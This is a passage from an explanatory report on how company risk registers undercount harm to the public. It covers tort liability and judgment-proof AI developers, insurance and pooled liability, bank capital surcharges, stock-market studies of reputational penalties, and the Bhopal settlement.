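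Companies can use risk limits set by others. Burnup and Smith, two risk consultants, write that firms widely use HSE's 2001 publication to set the bounds of their own tolerable region. A plant could therefore keep a financial severity scale for its board and still judge the danger to its neighbors by HSE's numbers.

Public limits are also disputed. The UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) argued that regulators and companies had come to treat ALARP as a demand for ever lower risk. The nuclear regulator had divided HSE's figure of one in a million by 5%, which it assumed to be the added risk of fatal cancer per sievert of radiation. The result is 0.02 millisieverts a year, the dose to the public below which inspectors need not press for further cuts. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures.

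The review called that target overly conservative and said it raised costs without making anyone meaningfully safer. It also said that ministers should define tolerable nuclear risk, because the definition depends on how society values the benefits and dangers of nuclear power. In March 2026 the UK government agreed to do so and promised findings from an expert panel by June, but left HSE's numbers for other industries unchanged. At the end of September, Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that some of the promised clarifications of risk definitions were more than 90 days late.

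## Economic theory: how much of a public harm reaches the company

Most severity scales measure the company's own losses. That wouldn't matter if the company bore the full cost of every harm it did to the public. A leak that did $50 million of harm to the neighbors would then appear in the register as a $50 million loss, and managers who cared only about profit would spend the right amount to prevent it. Economists call the part of a harm that the company doesn't bear an externality. It makes a dangerous activity look cheaper to the company than it is, so the company takes too little care and does too much of the activity.

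Tort law, which lets people sue those who injure them, is supposed to make companies bear the cost of the harm they cause, but they bear only part of it.

### Harm that never becomes a payment

Victims of some harms have no legal claim. Neighbors whose homes lose value after a chemical accident may be unable to recover the loss, and US courts often refuse damages for purely financial or emotional injuries. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, wants courts to allow more such claims when an AI model does something that would be serious wrongdoing if a person did it.

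Many claims also require proof of negligence, meaning the company took less than reasonable care. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that people harmed by AI will struggle to prove negligence. They would have to name a reasonable step that would have prevented the injury, and he says that under current law "don't build it" is not such a step. Ramakrishnan disagrees, citing a Pennsylvania decision that a drug company breaches its duty if it knowingly sells a drug too harmful for anyone to use. He expects courts to treat the release of a dangerous model the same way.

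Legislators can also bar some lawsuits against companies. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball proposes shielding developers from tort claims over users' misuse of their models if the developers accept private oversight. The oversight might prevent more harm than the lawsuits would have, but the developer would bear a smaller share of the harm that remained.

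Other victims have a good claim but can't trace the harm to a developer. Suppose criminals use an AI model to attack a hospital's computers. There may be a log of what they did if they used the model through the developer's servers, but if they downloaded a copy and ran it themselves, the hospital may never learn which model it was. Ramakrishnan points out that this rewards developers for making models downloadable, which is the riskier kind of release. He also notes that courts have relaxed the rules of proof when whole groups of victims would otherwise get nothing, as they did for people with cancers caused by asbestos.

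Some victims could win but don't sue. If a faulty system costs a million people $200 each, the total harm is $200 million, but hardly anyone would hire a lawyer over $200. Class actions help, though not in every case.

In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan separate companies that escape claims from companies that can't pay them. Earlier writers had often treated these as one problem, but they call for different remedies. If only one victim in four sues, a court could make the company face the full cost by awarding each victim who sues four times their harm. But higher damages have no effect once the company has run out of money.

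### The judgment-proof problem

A company is judgment-proof when it can't pay the full damages a court could order. Shavell (1986) explains in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 treats an accident that would make him liable for $100,000 the same as one that would make him liable for $30,000, because he loses everything he has in both. He also gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering a nuclear plant. An accident could do billions of dollars of damage, but the utility can lose only $100 million, so it might build the plant anyway and then spend too little on safety.

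In the model, a company spends x on care, and the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. An accident does harm L, and the company has assets A. The best level of care for society minimizes:

x + p(x)L

Under strict liability, where the company must pay for the harm however careful it was, a company that is neutral about risk minimizes:

x + p(x)A

The company stops adding safeguards when another dollar spent on them reduces its own expected losses by only one dollar. That dollar would prevent L/A dollars of expected harm, where L is the possible harm and A is the company's assets. If the possible harm is 50 times the assets, the company will turn down a safeguard that prevents $49 of expected harm for every dollar it costs.

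This result extends to the other ways that harm fails to reach the company. Let q be the share of harm that liability reaches. The company's expected loss is then:

E[q × min(L, A)]

E is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. The formula is exact if q is the chance that the company has to pay for an accident at all. If victims can recover only a fixed fraction q of each loss, min(qL, A) is more accurate, because even half of an enormous harm can still bankrupt the company.

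Suppose an AI developer has assets of $100 billion and is liable for every harm it causes, so q is 1. Each year it faces two possible accidents.

| Harm to the public | Probability | Expected harm | Company's loss | Company's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 1% | $0.1 billion | $10 billion | $0.1 billion |
| $5 trillion | 0.1% | $5 billion | $100 billion | $0.1 billion |
| Total | | $5.1 billion | | $0.2 billion |

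The company bears about 4% of the expected harm, and the two accidents rank equally in its risk register, as the factory fire and the contaminated product did.

The developer could remove the risk of the larger accident for $1 billion a year. This would save society an expected $5 billion a year but save the company only $0.1 billion, so a company that considered only its own losses would refuse. It would need assets of $1 trillion to break even. A cheaper precaution that reduced the harm from $5 trillion to $1 trillion would save the company nothing.

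The formula omits fines, lost customers and reputational loss, but adding them wouldn't help much with the larger accident. Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so A limits their total loss however many kinds of loss the company counts. Managers have other things to lose, such as their jobs and, if they commit crimes, their freedom. Shavell suggests criminal penalties for this reason, though he notes they are costly to impose.

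The value of A isn't obvious for a young company whose worth is mostly expected profits. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asked which AI developers could survive a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Using mid-2025 figures, he judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay, that smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere would probably go bankrupt, and that OpenAI and Anthropic might survive if investors gave them more money.

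The utility PG&E reached the limit when it filed for bankruptcy after its equipment started California's Camp Fire. A catastrophe can cost far more than $20 billion. Friedman (2025), in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, enough to bankrupt any AI developer.

At the extreme, an AI system might kill everyone or leave no working courts. Nobody could collect damages, so q would be zero and the worst outcome would add nothing to the company's expected liability. The owners would also lose the company and probably their lives, which may well frighten them more than any lawsuit. But a financial register would record human extinction as a loss of at most $100 billion, the same as an ordinary bankruptcy.

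### Negligence when the company can't pay

Shavell found that the judgment-proof problem is less severe under negligence rules than under strict liability. A company that takes reasonable care escapes liability altogether under negligence, so it may take that much care even when its assets are smaller than the harm. Under strict liability, more care only makes a lawsuit less likely.

Ramakrishnan uses this result to defend negligence as the main rule for AI. In his example, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause a $200 billion catastrophe and can choose among three safety programs. The last two columns of the table show its costs under strict liability.

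| Program | Cost | Probability of catastrophe | Expected harm | Company's expected loss | Company's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million | $205 million |

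Under strict liability, the developer picks the basic program, although the comprehensive one is by far the best for society. If the rule is negligence instead, and the developer expects courts to accept the advanced program as reasonable care, it can pay $50 million and owe nothing further, which is less than $60 million.

Ramakrishnan says a negligence rule gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt either of the stronger programs. His numbers support this for the advanced program but not for the comprehensive one. If courts required the comprehensive program, the developer would have to spend $200 million to avoid a total cost of $60 million, so it would do better to stay negligent and risk bankruptcy. Shavell proved more generally that a company with few enough assets acts negligently under either rule.

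### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes making companies pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. Courts would award punitive damages, which are damages beyond the victim's loss, for smaller accidents that companies can pay for. If an accident resulted from the same kind of failure that could cause a catastrophe, the court would add an amount for the catastrophe that didn't happen. According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the aim is for developers to expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause.

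In the example with two accidents, the $5 trillion accident causes $5 billion of expected harm a year, and the company already expects to lose $0.1 billion a year from it. Punitive damages would have to make up the other $4.9 billion a year in expected losses. If the only warning is the $10 billion accident, which has a 1% chance of happening each year, the court would have to add $490 billion to the damages for that accident, but the company has only $100 billion.

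The threat of punitive damages would still help. After paying $10 billion in compensation, the company could lose its remaining $90 billion to them, which adds $0.9 billion a year to its expected loss. If it could avoid the punitive damages by removing the larger risk, the $1 billion precaution would just pay for itself. Punitive damages would work far better if small warning incidents were frequent. With ten a year, the court could add $490 million to the compensation for each, and the company could afford to pay.

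So the proposal depends on how often a developer has small accidents before a large one. Weil wrote for the Institute for Law & AI that his mechanism would not work for catastrophic risks that are unlikely to produce warning shots. He also sees a danger that developers would prevent the small accidents without reducing the catastrophic risk. He would therefore base punitive damages heavily on how closely the small accident is linked to the catastrophic risk, so that developers would gain little by preventing only the small accidents.

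Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, also objects that this use of punitive damages has no precedent and may violate the constitutional right to due process. Trout adds that suitable near misses may be hard to find, that juries' estimates of the link to a catastrophe would vary widely, and that developers might decide that good lawyers are a safer investment than safety research. Weil concedes that courts currently require malice or recklessness for punitive damages and don't base them on harm that never happened, so he thinks legislation is the more likely route. He addressed the difficulty of estimating the risk in a commentary for LawAI, replying that every program to reduce AI risk depends on such an estimate, at least implicitly. That is true, but a regulator can require a sensible precaution based on a rough estimate, while a court has to put a figure on the damages.

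Liability also affects what companies write down. Ramakrishnan warns that when a developer tests for dangers, it creates evidence that plaintiffs can use to show that the company knew about the risk and should pay punitive damages. The same evidence can help the company prove that it took care. But a lawyer might well advise against listing a $5 trillion harm in the risk register, particularly next to a $1 billion precaution that the company rejected.

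### Compulsory insurance

Governments could instead require developers to insure against the harm they might do. In the example, full insurance at a fair price would cost $5.1 billion a year. Removing the larger risk would cut the premium by $5 billion, so the developer would be willing to spend $1 billion to do it.

Few judgment-proof companies would buy this insurance voluntarily. If the man with $30,000 in Shavell's example insures against the full $100,000, 70% of his premium pays for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. In Shavell's model, a risk-neutral company buys no cover.

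Compulsory insurance works only if the insurer can see how careful the company is. If it can't, it charges careful and careless companies the same premium, and a fully insured company has no financial reason to take care. Shavell gives the example of a utility whose insurer can't tell how well the utility trains its operators. Insurers may have the same difficulty with AI developers, since much of their safety depends on testing and judgment that outsiders seldom see.

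Insurers also have limits. Trout's figure of $20 billion for one company is 0.4% of the $5 trillion harm, and all US property and casualty insurers together have a surplus of about $1.1 trillion. He adds that existing policies almost certainly exclude losses from war-like acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, which include much of what people fear from AI.

Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, still favors compulsory insurance for catastrophes because he thinks a specialist insurer, ideally one owned jointly by the developers, could correct for overconfident founders, the race for market share and the tendency to leave safety research to others. He doesn't expect the insurance to do much about the largest developers' inability to pay.

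In his 2024 paper, Trout proposed that the government charge developers a fee before they train a powerful model, based on the expected harm. Experts would estimate the risk in a survey that rewards honest answers. A fee has a large advantage over damages because the developer only has to be able to pay for the expected harm. Our developer could pay a fee of $5 billion a year but could never pay $5 trillion in damages. The fee is hard to set correctly, and Trout says the survey method needs more testing.

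### Pooled liability for nuclear accidents

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power and passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Reactor owners take on all liability for damages to the public and give up most of their legal defenses after a severe release of radiation. In return, the law caps what they owe.

The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes two layers of funding for damages from a nuclear accident. Each plant site carries $500 million of private insurance. If damages exceed that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the pool share the excess equally, up to about $166 million per reactor. Together the layers provide about $16.3 billion. Congress would decide whether to pay for damages beyond that.

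The largest test so far was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, insurers advanced living expenses to families who evacuated and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. Victims got money quickly, which is the main argument for the system. No US accident has exhausted the first layer.

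Critics call the cap a subsidy because it spares the industry the cost of the worst accidents. The Congressional Research Service compares the cap with damages to the public from the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, where three reactors released radiation. Those damages exceeded $90 billion. The cap for a similar accident at three US reactors would be $47.8 billion.

Pooling also does little to make the owner of a dangerous reactor more careful. After a bad accident, that owner pays the same assessment per reactor as everyone else in the pool. The owner does have other reasons for care, since it may lose its plant in an accident and federal inspectors can shut the plant down beforehand. Trout makes a similar criticism of the fees that the government once charged for its own share of the cover. Those fees depended on a plant's power output, so an owner could lower them only by building a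 smaller plant.

Friedman proposes pooled liability for AI without a fixed cap. If a catastrophe cost more than the developer responsible could pay, the others would cover the excess in proportion to how risky each of them was. With five developers worth $100 billion each, victims of the $5 trillion accident could recover up to $500 billion, or 10% of the harm. The developer that caused it would still lose only its own $100 billion, so its own financial incentive to prevent the accident wouldn't change. Friedman is counting on the other four to monitor it, because they would now have a new reason to do so. This monitoring might work in a small industry whose members understand each other's technology, though they are also competitors who keep secrets from each other.

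A nuclear-style system would also need a clear trigger. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns of disputes over what counts as an AI incident and how much cover each level of severity requires. A radiation release is much easier to recognize than, say, an AI system's contribution to a financial panic.

### Charging banks for harm to the financial system

Bank regulators had to deal with a harm that lawsuits could not compensate. When a large bank fails, other banks lose money and cut lending, and people who never dealt with the failed bank can lose their jobs. They can't sue the bank for that, and it would have no money left to pay them.

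After the 2008 crisis, economists tried to measure this danger. Acharya, Pedersen, Philippon and Richardson, in *Measuring Systemic Risk* (2017), used marginal expected shortfall, which is a bank's average loss on the days when the whole system does worst, for example the worst 5% of days. If wᵢ is a bank's share of the system and MESᵢ is its marginal expected shortfall, the system's expected loss on those days is the sum over all banks:

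Σ wᵢ × MESᵢ

Suppose two banks of equal size each lose 8% on their own worst days. One has its bad days at random, while the other has them when every other bank is in trouble too. Assessed separately, the two look equally risky, but the second adds much more to a crisis because no other bank can take over its lending. One proposal is to tax banks on this contribution, measured by how badly each bank does in a crisis. That measure doesn't show how much of the crisis the bank caused.

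The Basel Committee's surcharge for global systemically important banks comes closer to measuring harm outside the bank. It is based on a score for how much a bank's failure would damage the financial system, regardless of how likely that failure is. The score has five equally weighted parts: size, links to other institutions, how hard the bank's services would be to replace, complexity, and cross-border activity. A bank with 5% of the total on every indicator scores 500 and must hold extra capital equal to 2.5% of its risk-weighted assets, or $25 billion on $1 trillion of such assets.

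In *Calibrating the GSIB Surcharge* (2015), the US Federal Reserve explained how it tied a very large bank's capital surcharge to the harm the bank's failure would cause. It wanted the expected damage from that failure to be no greater than the expected damage from the failure of a large but not systemically important bank. If the very large bank's failure would do five times as much damage, that bank needs enough capital to make its failure one-fifth as likely.

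The regulator estimated the harm from outside and made the bank bear a cost for it in advance, without requiring the bank to value the harm in its own accounts or the victims to prove anything. Banks have found ways to reduce that cost, such as shrinking some activities around the reporting date, and in 2024 the Basel Committee proposed using averages over the year to stop this.

A capital surcharge suits banks because much of the harm they do to the financial system comes from running out of capital. An AI developer could hold ample capital and still release a model that helps someone make a bioweapon, so a surcharge for AI would have to fund safeguards or reduce the probability of disaster in some other way. Regulators would also need a way to score each developer. Friedman suggests setting each developer's share of pooled liability from inputs such as computing power and AI revenue, much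 as US deposit insurance charges banks by formula. Both inputs are easy to measure, but a small developer with poor security could be more dangerous than a large one with good security and still pay less under the formula.

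## Stock market studies: whether harm to the public costs a company its reputation

A company may avoid paying damages for a harm and still lose customers, staff and investors because of it. Many risk registers include such losses. The ammonia plant's entry included $1 million for bad press, and the sample severity scales in COSO's guidance rate prolonged hostile press coverage alongside financial losses. If a company's reputational loss rose in proportion to the harm it did to the public, its managers could leave that harm out of the register and still rank their risks sensibly.

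### Reputation as a stand-in for harm

Vien (2025), in *A whopping 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI*, reports that most of the large US companies in the S&P 500 now tell investors that AI is a material risk, and that damage to reputation worries them most. The law firm Jones Walker puts the share that mention reputational risk from AI at 38%, more than for any other AI risk. Its examples include a discriminatory hiring algorithm that makes headlines and a chatbot whose offensive replies spread as screenshots. In both cases, the company's reputation suffers because the public learns that its software treated someone badly.

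If managers use reputation as a stand-in for public harm, they don't have to agree on what an injury is worth in dollars. Reputational damage can come sooner, since a newspaper can publish within a day and a lawsuit takes years. Bad press may also hurt a company over harms that the law ignores, such as the lost value of homes near a plant.

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, criticized this habit in *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004). He called the danger to an organization's reputation a secondary risk, and argued that it was becoming as important to organizations as the dangers they were supposed to control. People who expect blame write disclaimers, keep records that will look good at an inquiry and avoid judgments they might have to defend.

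For example, the manager of the ammonia plant could reduce the expected cost of bad press by installing gas detectors or by hiring a crisis communications firm. If the firm is cheaper and limits press coverage equally well, hiring it would lower the expected cost in the risk register by as much as the detectors would, without protecting the neighbors from a gas leak.

Power's criticism is about what managers pay attention to. Economists have used share prices to test the related question of whether harm to the public damages a company's reputation at all.

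### How an event study measures reputation

An event study compares a company's share price after some news with what the price would probably have been without it. Researchers first estimate how the shares normally move with the market. If R is the return on the company's shares on a given day and Rₘ is the return on the whole market, the abnormal return is:

AR = R − (α + βRₘ)

Here α is the shares' usual daily return when the market is flat, and β is how strongly the shares move with the market. Researchers estimate both from earlier trading, often about a year's worth, then add up the abnormal returns over the few days around the announcement.

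Suppose a company worth $10 billion has an α of zero and a β of 1.2. On the day the newspapers report a toxic spill, the market falls 1% and the company's shares fall 4.2%. The model predicts a fall of 1.2%, so the abnormal return is −3%, a loss of $300 million. If the company later pays $120 million in fines and damages and $60 million for the cleanup, the remaining $120 million is its reputational loss. Shares are a claim on future profits, so they are worth less today if investors expect customers to leave or lenders to charge more.

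The subtraction is the weak point because the $120 million includes any other losses investors expect from the spill, such as the cost of stricter inspections or the lost profit from a practice the company has to stop. The figure will also be wrong if investors misjudged the fine or if rumors had already pushed the share price down. In the United States, news of an investigation, the charges and the penalty may come out years apart, so researchers have to decide which announcement's effect to measure.

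### Environmental violations in the United States

Pollution is a good test because most of its victims have no dealings with the polluter. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) covers violations by listed US companies. According to a summary of the paper by the asset manager Mirova, the sample was 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, with fines documented for 148.

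*Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Karpoff, Lott and Rankine, 1999), an earlier version of the work, describes some of the cases. In one of them, a storage tank belonging to the energy company Kerr-McGee ruptured in 1986 and spread radioactive uranium hexafluoride gas over part of eastern Oklahoma, and nearby residents sued. The researchers found their cases in the index of *The Wall Street Journal* and kept only companies with share price data for the day of the first report and for at least 60 of the previous 250 trading days. The sample therefore leaves out violations that nobody discovered or that the newspaper did not report.

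According to Mirova, share prices fell by an average of 1.69% over two days when the first report was an allegation, and by 1.58% when it was a formal charge. But Karpoff and colleagues found that the losses were about as large as the legal penalties and rose with them. They concluded that polluters are disciplined mainly by the law rather than by damage to their reputations.

In the cases with penalty data, the average fine or damage award was $13.2 million and the average bill for cleanup or compliance was $93.6 million. These penalties averaged 2.26% of the company's market value, while the average loss in share value was only 0.62%, less than the legal costs alone. This doesn't mean pollution improves a company's reputation, because investors may have expected some of the cost before the first report, and a few small companies with ruinous bills could have pulled up the average penalty.

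Some cases reached the newspaper only when the company settled. Mirova reports that without those cases, the reputational part was about 20.5% of the loss in share value, but the researchers could not distinguish it statistically from zero. A modest reputational loss is therefore possible, but one large enough to make reputation a good measure of harm to the neighbors looks unlikely for violations like these.

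Companies' and customers' attitudes to pollution may have changed since 2000. In *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019) repeated the original analysis, got the same results, and then applied the analysis to newer cases. According to *Wehrly MidYear Report*, no ready-made data existed for this kind of work, so Wehrly and three student assistants searched major newspapers for violations from January 2000 onward.

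In the newer cases, share prices fell by less. Despite two more decades of public concern about the environment, the average reputational penalty in the days after the news was again too small to distinguish from zero. The average legal penalty had risen in dollars but fallen relative to the companies' market value. In a related undergraduate thesis, *Investor Assessment of Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, Brady (2018) suggests that investors were less surprised by each new violation because they had started paying more attention to environmental conduct. A simpler explanation for the smaller price falls is that investors had less to lose, since legal penalties were a smaller share of the companies' value.

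### Financial misconduct in the United Kingdom

Armour, Mayer and Polo (2015), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, studied announcements that were much easier to interpret. Between 2001 and January 2011, the UK's Financial Services Authority and the London Stock Exchange normally announced a case only after they had finished investigating and set the penalty. Investors almost never sued afterward. The market therefore usually learned of the misconduct, the fine and any compensation from a single press statement.

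The regulators published 341 cases in that period. The researchers dropped those against individuals and unlisted companies, which left 83. They reduced these to 40 by removing 28 in which the news had come out early, 7 in which the regulator hadn't stated the compensation, 3 in which the company had changed owners and 5 in which other news about the company appeared at the same time.

In 26 of the 40, the company had harmed its own customers or investors, for example by selling unsuitable mortgage products. In the other 14, it had harmed third parties. The table gives average results as a percentage of the company's market value, over three days around the announcement.

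| Who was harmed | Abnormal return | Fine | Compensation | Reputational loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers or investors (26 cases) | −2.62% | 0.13% | 0.18% | 2.31% |
| Third parties (14 cases) | +0.24% | 0.19% | 0 | None (0.43% gain) |
| All 40 cases | −1.68% | 0.15% | 0.12% | 1.41% |

The gain in the third-party cases is too small to distinguish from zero. Armour and colleagues suggest that some investors may have been relieved that the regulator had found nothing worse, such as cheated customers.

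Their headline result is that reputational losses are nearly nine times the size of fines. That ratio covers all 40 cases and leaves out compensation. Compared with fines and compensation together, the reputational loss was about five times as large, or about seven times when the victims were customers or investors. A bank that mis-sells a product should therefore worry more about its reputation than about fines and compensation, whichever ratio is used, but the reverse is true for a bank that fails to stop money laundering.

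The researchers also checked whether the losses were really profits the company would have to give up. If they were, shares should have fallen further after clearly profitable misconduct, such as mis-selling, than after other misconduct, such as careless handling of customers' data. They found no difference. The size of the penalty didn't predict the size of the reputational loss either.

The difference between the two groups is fairly robust. Controlling for company size, penalty, industry and the 2007 financial crisis reduces it from 2.8 to 1.5 percentage points, but it remains statistically significant. When the researchers restored most of the cases they had removed, bringing the sample to 80, the average fall shrank to 1.32% for harm to customers or investors, and third-party cases still showed no fall.

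The third-party group provides weaker evidence than the other group. It has only 14 cases, so an average reputational loss of nearly 2% is still consistent with the data. Seven of the offenses were failures to report transactions properly, and four were lapses in controls against money laundering. Money laundering can do great harm, but these offenses didn't physically injure any identifiable person, so they can't show how investors would respond if a company visibly injured a large number of strangers.

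### Why trading partners react

The usual explanation is that customers, lenders and suppliers change their terms when they fear for themselves. A saver who learns that a bank sold bad products to other savers has reason to think it may do the same to her, so she moves her money. If the same bank lets a criminal launder money, her deposit is as safe as before. She may disapprove, but she gains nothing from the nuisance of moving her account.

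Karpoff, Lott and Rankine give the example of an electroplating company that dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer. The dumping harms fishermen downstream, but they aren't the company's customers, and it doesn't affect the quality of the metal the customers receive.

Accounting fraud is a useful comparison because its victims are investors, who then have reason to doubt the company's later accounts and can immediately demand better terms. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, attribute about two-thirds of the loss in share value to damaged reputation, a loss more than 7.5 times the legal penalty.

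The same mechanism sometimes protects third parties. A company that falsifies its pollution records might also falsify its quality tests, so its customers could become wary. Some customers will pay more to avoid a polluter whether or not they are in danger. A company may also need the cooperation of people it has harmed. Karpoff, Lott and Rankine mention that a waste incineration company with a bad record might pay more to find its next site, because residents can object even though they have no contract with the company.

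These exceptions depend on what the accident reveals and whose cooperation the company needs, not on how many people it hurt. A small spill that exposes forged records could damage a company's reputation more than a large one caused by an honest mistake.

### Evidence on the other side

Investors may care about social harm before any particular company causes it. In *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, Ceccarelli and Wang (2026) studied US share prices after OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. They excluded technology companies to focus on firms that use AI rather than develop it. Over about two weeks, shares of companies with the lowest environmental, social and governance (ESG) scores before the release did roughly 4 percentage points worse than shares of those with the highest.

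The gap was larger among companies more exposed to AI, and it came mainly from the social part of the score, particularly the handling of private data. The price of options that pay out if a share collapses also rose more for companies that managed social risks badly. However, analysts did not change their profit forecasts differently for the two groups. Ceccarelli and Wang conclude that investors had begun to demand a higher return for holding shares that an AI scandal might hit. That would make it more expensive for a careless company to raise money, which would put pressure on it to improve.

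But the expected losses in their model include fines and legal liability as well as damage to reputation, and data leaks often harm the company's own customers. The results fit the view that investors price in harm that is likely to cost the company money, but they don't show that investors price in harm to people who have no dealings with it.

Share prices are also a narrow measure. A boycott that builds over a year, or a slow loss of good engineers, affects a three-day return only if investors expect it. Armour and colleagues found that the falls were not reversed within ten days of the announcement, but ten days is still a short period. If staff and customers both left an AI developer in protest, the loss of staff could matter more, because the company depends on a few hundred researchers. Managers may also fear disgrace for personal reasons that never affect the share price.

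Many AI developers have had no share price to study. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared AI incidents with company filings and had to leave out private companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Of the companies in its filings data, only Alphabet was linked to more incidents than OpenAI.

Legal penalties have also grown since 2009, when *The Times* dismissed fines from the UK regulator as "just another cost of doing business." In VoxEU's *Regulatory sanctions and reputational damage in financial markets*, Armour and his coauthors note that later penalties for rigging the LIBOR interest rate benchmark and currency markets were far larger than those they had studied. They argue that regulators should set much higher penalties when the victims are third parties, because reputational losses don't add to the fine in those cases. Legal costs can become enormous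 when a company hurts strangers, as BP's did after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. A company should therefore expect a larger loss from harming the public, but record most of it under fines and damages.

### Share prices after AI incidents

Research on AI incidents is newer, and there is much less of it. Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024), in *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, report an average abnormal return of −21.04% after incidents at US financial companies, more than twelve times the average fall in the UK enforcement cases.

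The sample has only five companies, so one collapse can dominate the average. Four falls of 1.3% and one of 100% would produce the same figure, about 21%. An abnormal return also includes the fines and lawsuit costs that investors expect the company to pay, so it doesn't measure reputational loss alone. The result is a reason to collect more cases, but it would be a poor basis for a number in a risk register.

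According to Allmendinger and colleagues, Jiang, Neyland and colleagues (2026) found that share prices react less to AI incidents when the company had already disclosed the risk to investors. Investors might have accounted for the risk when they read the disclosure, in which case the share price fell before the incident. Or the companies that disclose AI risks might be the largest ones, for which any single incident matters little.

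Whichever explanation is right, the finding is a problem for anyone who uses reputation as a measure of harm. Suppose two companies run the same faulty system, and it wrongly denies medical cover to 1,000 people at each. If one company had mentioned AI errors in its annual report, its shares might fall less, even though its patients were harmed just as much.

*How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026), by the economic consultancy Brattle, warns that news about one AI company can move related industries and sometimes the whole market. When it does, the market return that researchers subtract from the company's return already includes part of the reaction they want to measure.

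### Why the results don't extend to a catastrophe

The spillover problem would be much worse in a disaster. Suppose a developer's AI system causes one so severe that the whole market falls 20% and the developer's shares fall 25%. If the developer has an α of zero and a β of 1, the abnormal return is only −5%. The other 20 percentage points would count as ordinary market movement, although the developer caused it.

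Small cases are also a poor guide to how people would behave after a catastrophe. Buyers of electroplating could ignore a poisoned river because it didn't endanger them. If an AI model helped somebody kill 100,000 strangers, the developer's customers might well fear being next, and its employees might refuse to come to work. The distinction between second and third parties might then no longer matter, and the developer could lose nearly all its business. None of the share price studies includes an event remotely like this, so they can't show that a company's reputation would survive strangers' deaths on that scale.

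Shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth, so even a total loss of reputation would be a poor measure of the size of the harm. The method could also miss the reputational loss entirely. Suppose the developer in the earlier liability example had shares worth $100 billion, the same as its assets, and victims' claims took everything. Subtracting the $100 billion it paid from the $100 billion its shareholders lost would give a reputational loss of zero.

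## Accident records: Bhopal, Deepwater Horizon and the Camp Fire

The share price studies include no event that killed thousands of people outside the company, but accident records do. In 1984 a gas leak in the Indian city of Bhopal killed 5,295 people by the government's count, and Union Carbide, the American company behind the factory, settled for $470 million (Supreme Court of India, *Union of India v. Union Carbide Corporation*, 2023). In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig killed 11 people, and the accident cost BP about $65 billion (Bousso, *BP Deepwater Horizon costs balloon to $65 billion*, Reuters, 2018).

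Bhopal killed almost 500 times as many people as Deepwater Horizon, yet Union Carbide's settlement was less than 2% of what the spill cost BP, even after adjusting for inflation. A risk register that ranked the two accidents by company loss would put the oil spill far above the gas leak.

### Bhopal

The gas escaped on the night of December 2 from a pesticide factory owned by Union Carbide India Limited. Union Carbide Corporation, based in New York, owned 50.9% of that company. DW's *India* reports that more than half a million people were exposed.

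A 1985 law gave the Indian government the sole right to represent the victims. A New York judge dismissed the first lawsuits in 1986 because the witnesses and evidence were in India, so the government sued in Bhopal for about $3.3 billion. In February 1989, while the two sides were still fighting over interim payments, the Supreme Court approved the $470 million settlement.

That was 14% of the claim, but a plaintiff's claim is a poor measure of harm. The number of victims is a better one, and the court's estimates of that number turned out to be far too low.

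| Victims | Court's assumption in 1989 | Government's later count |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 3,000 | 5,295 |
| Temporary disabilities | 20,000 | 35,455 |
| Minor injuries | 50,000 | 527,894 |

The settlement comes to less than $830, before interest, for each person counted in the last column. The court had, however, allowed for more cases of permanent disability and of the most severe injuries than the government later found.

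The judges accepted the sum partly because thousands of destitute survivors needed money quickly. They also doubted that India could collect more. Union Carbide's assets in India were worth about 1 billion rupees, roughly an eighth of the settlement. To get beyond those assets, the government would have needed an American court to enforce the judgment, and the company could have argued there that India's stricter liability rules violated due process. In practice, liability is limited to what a court can reach, so a company can be judgment-proof in the country where it does the harm even if its parent is solvent elsewhere.

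The victims and the Indian state bore the rest. In 1991 the Supreme Court held that the government should make up any shortfall and insure about 100,000 people who might fall ill later. The government never bought the insurance. In 2010 it asked the court to make Union Carbide pay more. By 2022 it put its own spending on relief and rehabilitation at 49.5 billion rupees, or about $600 million.

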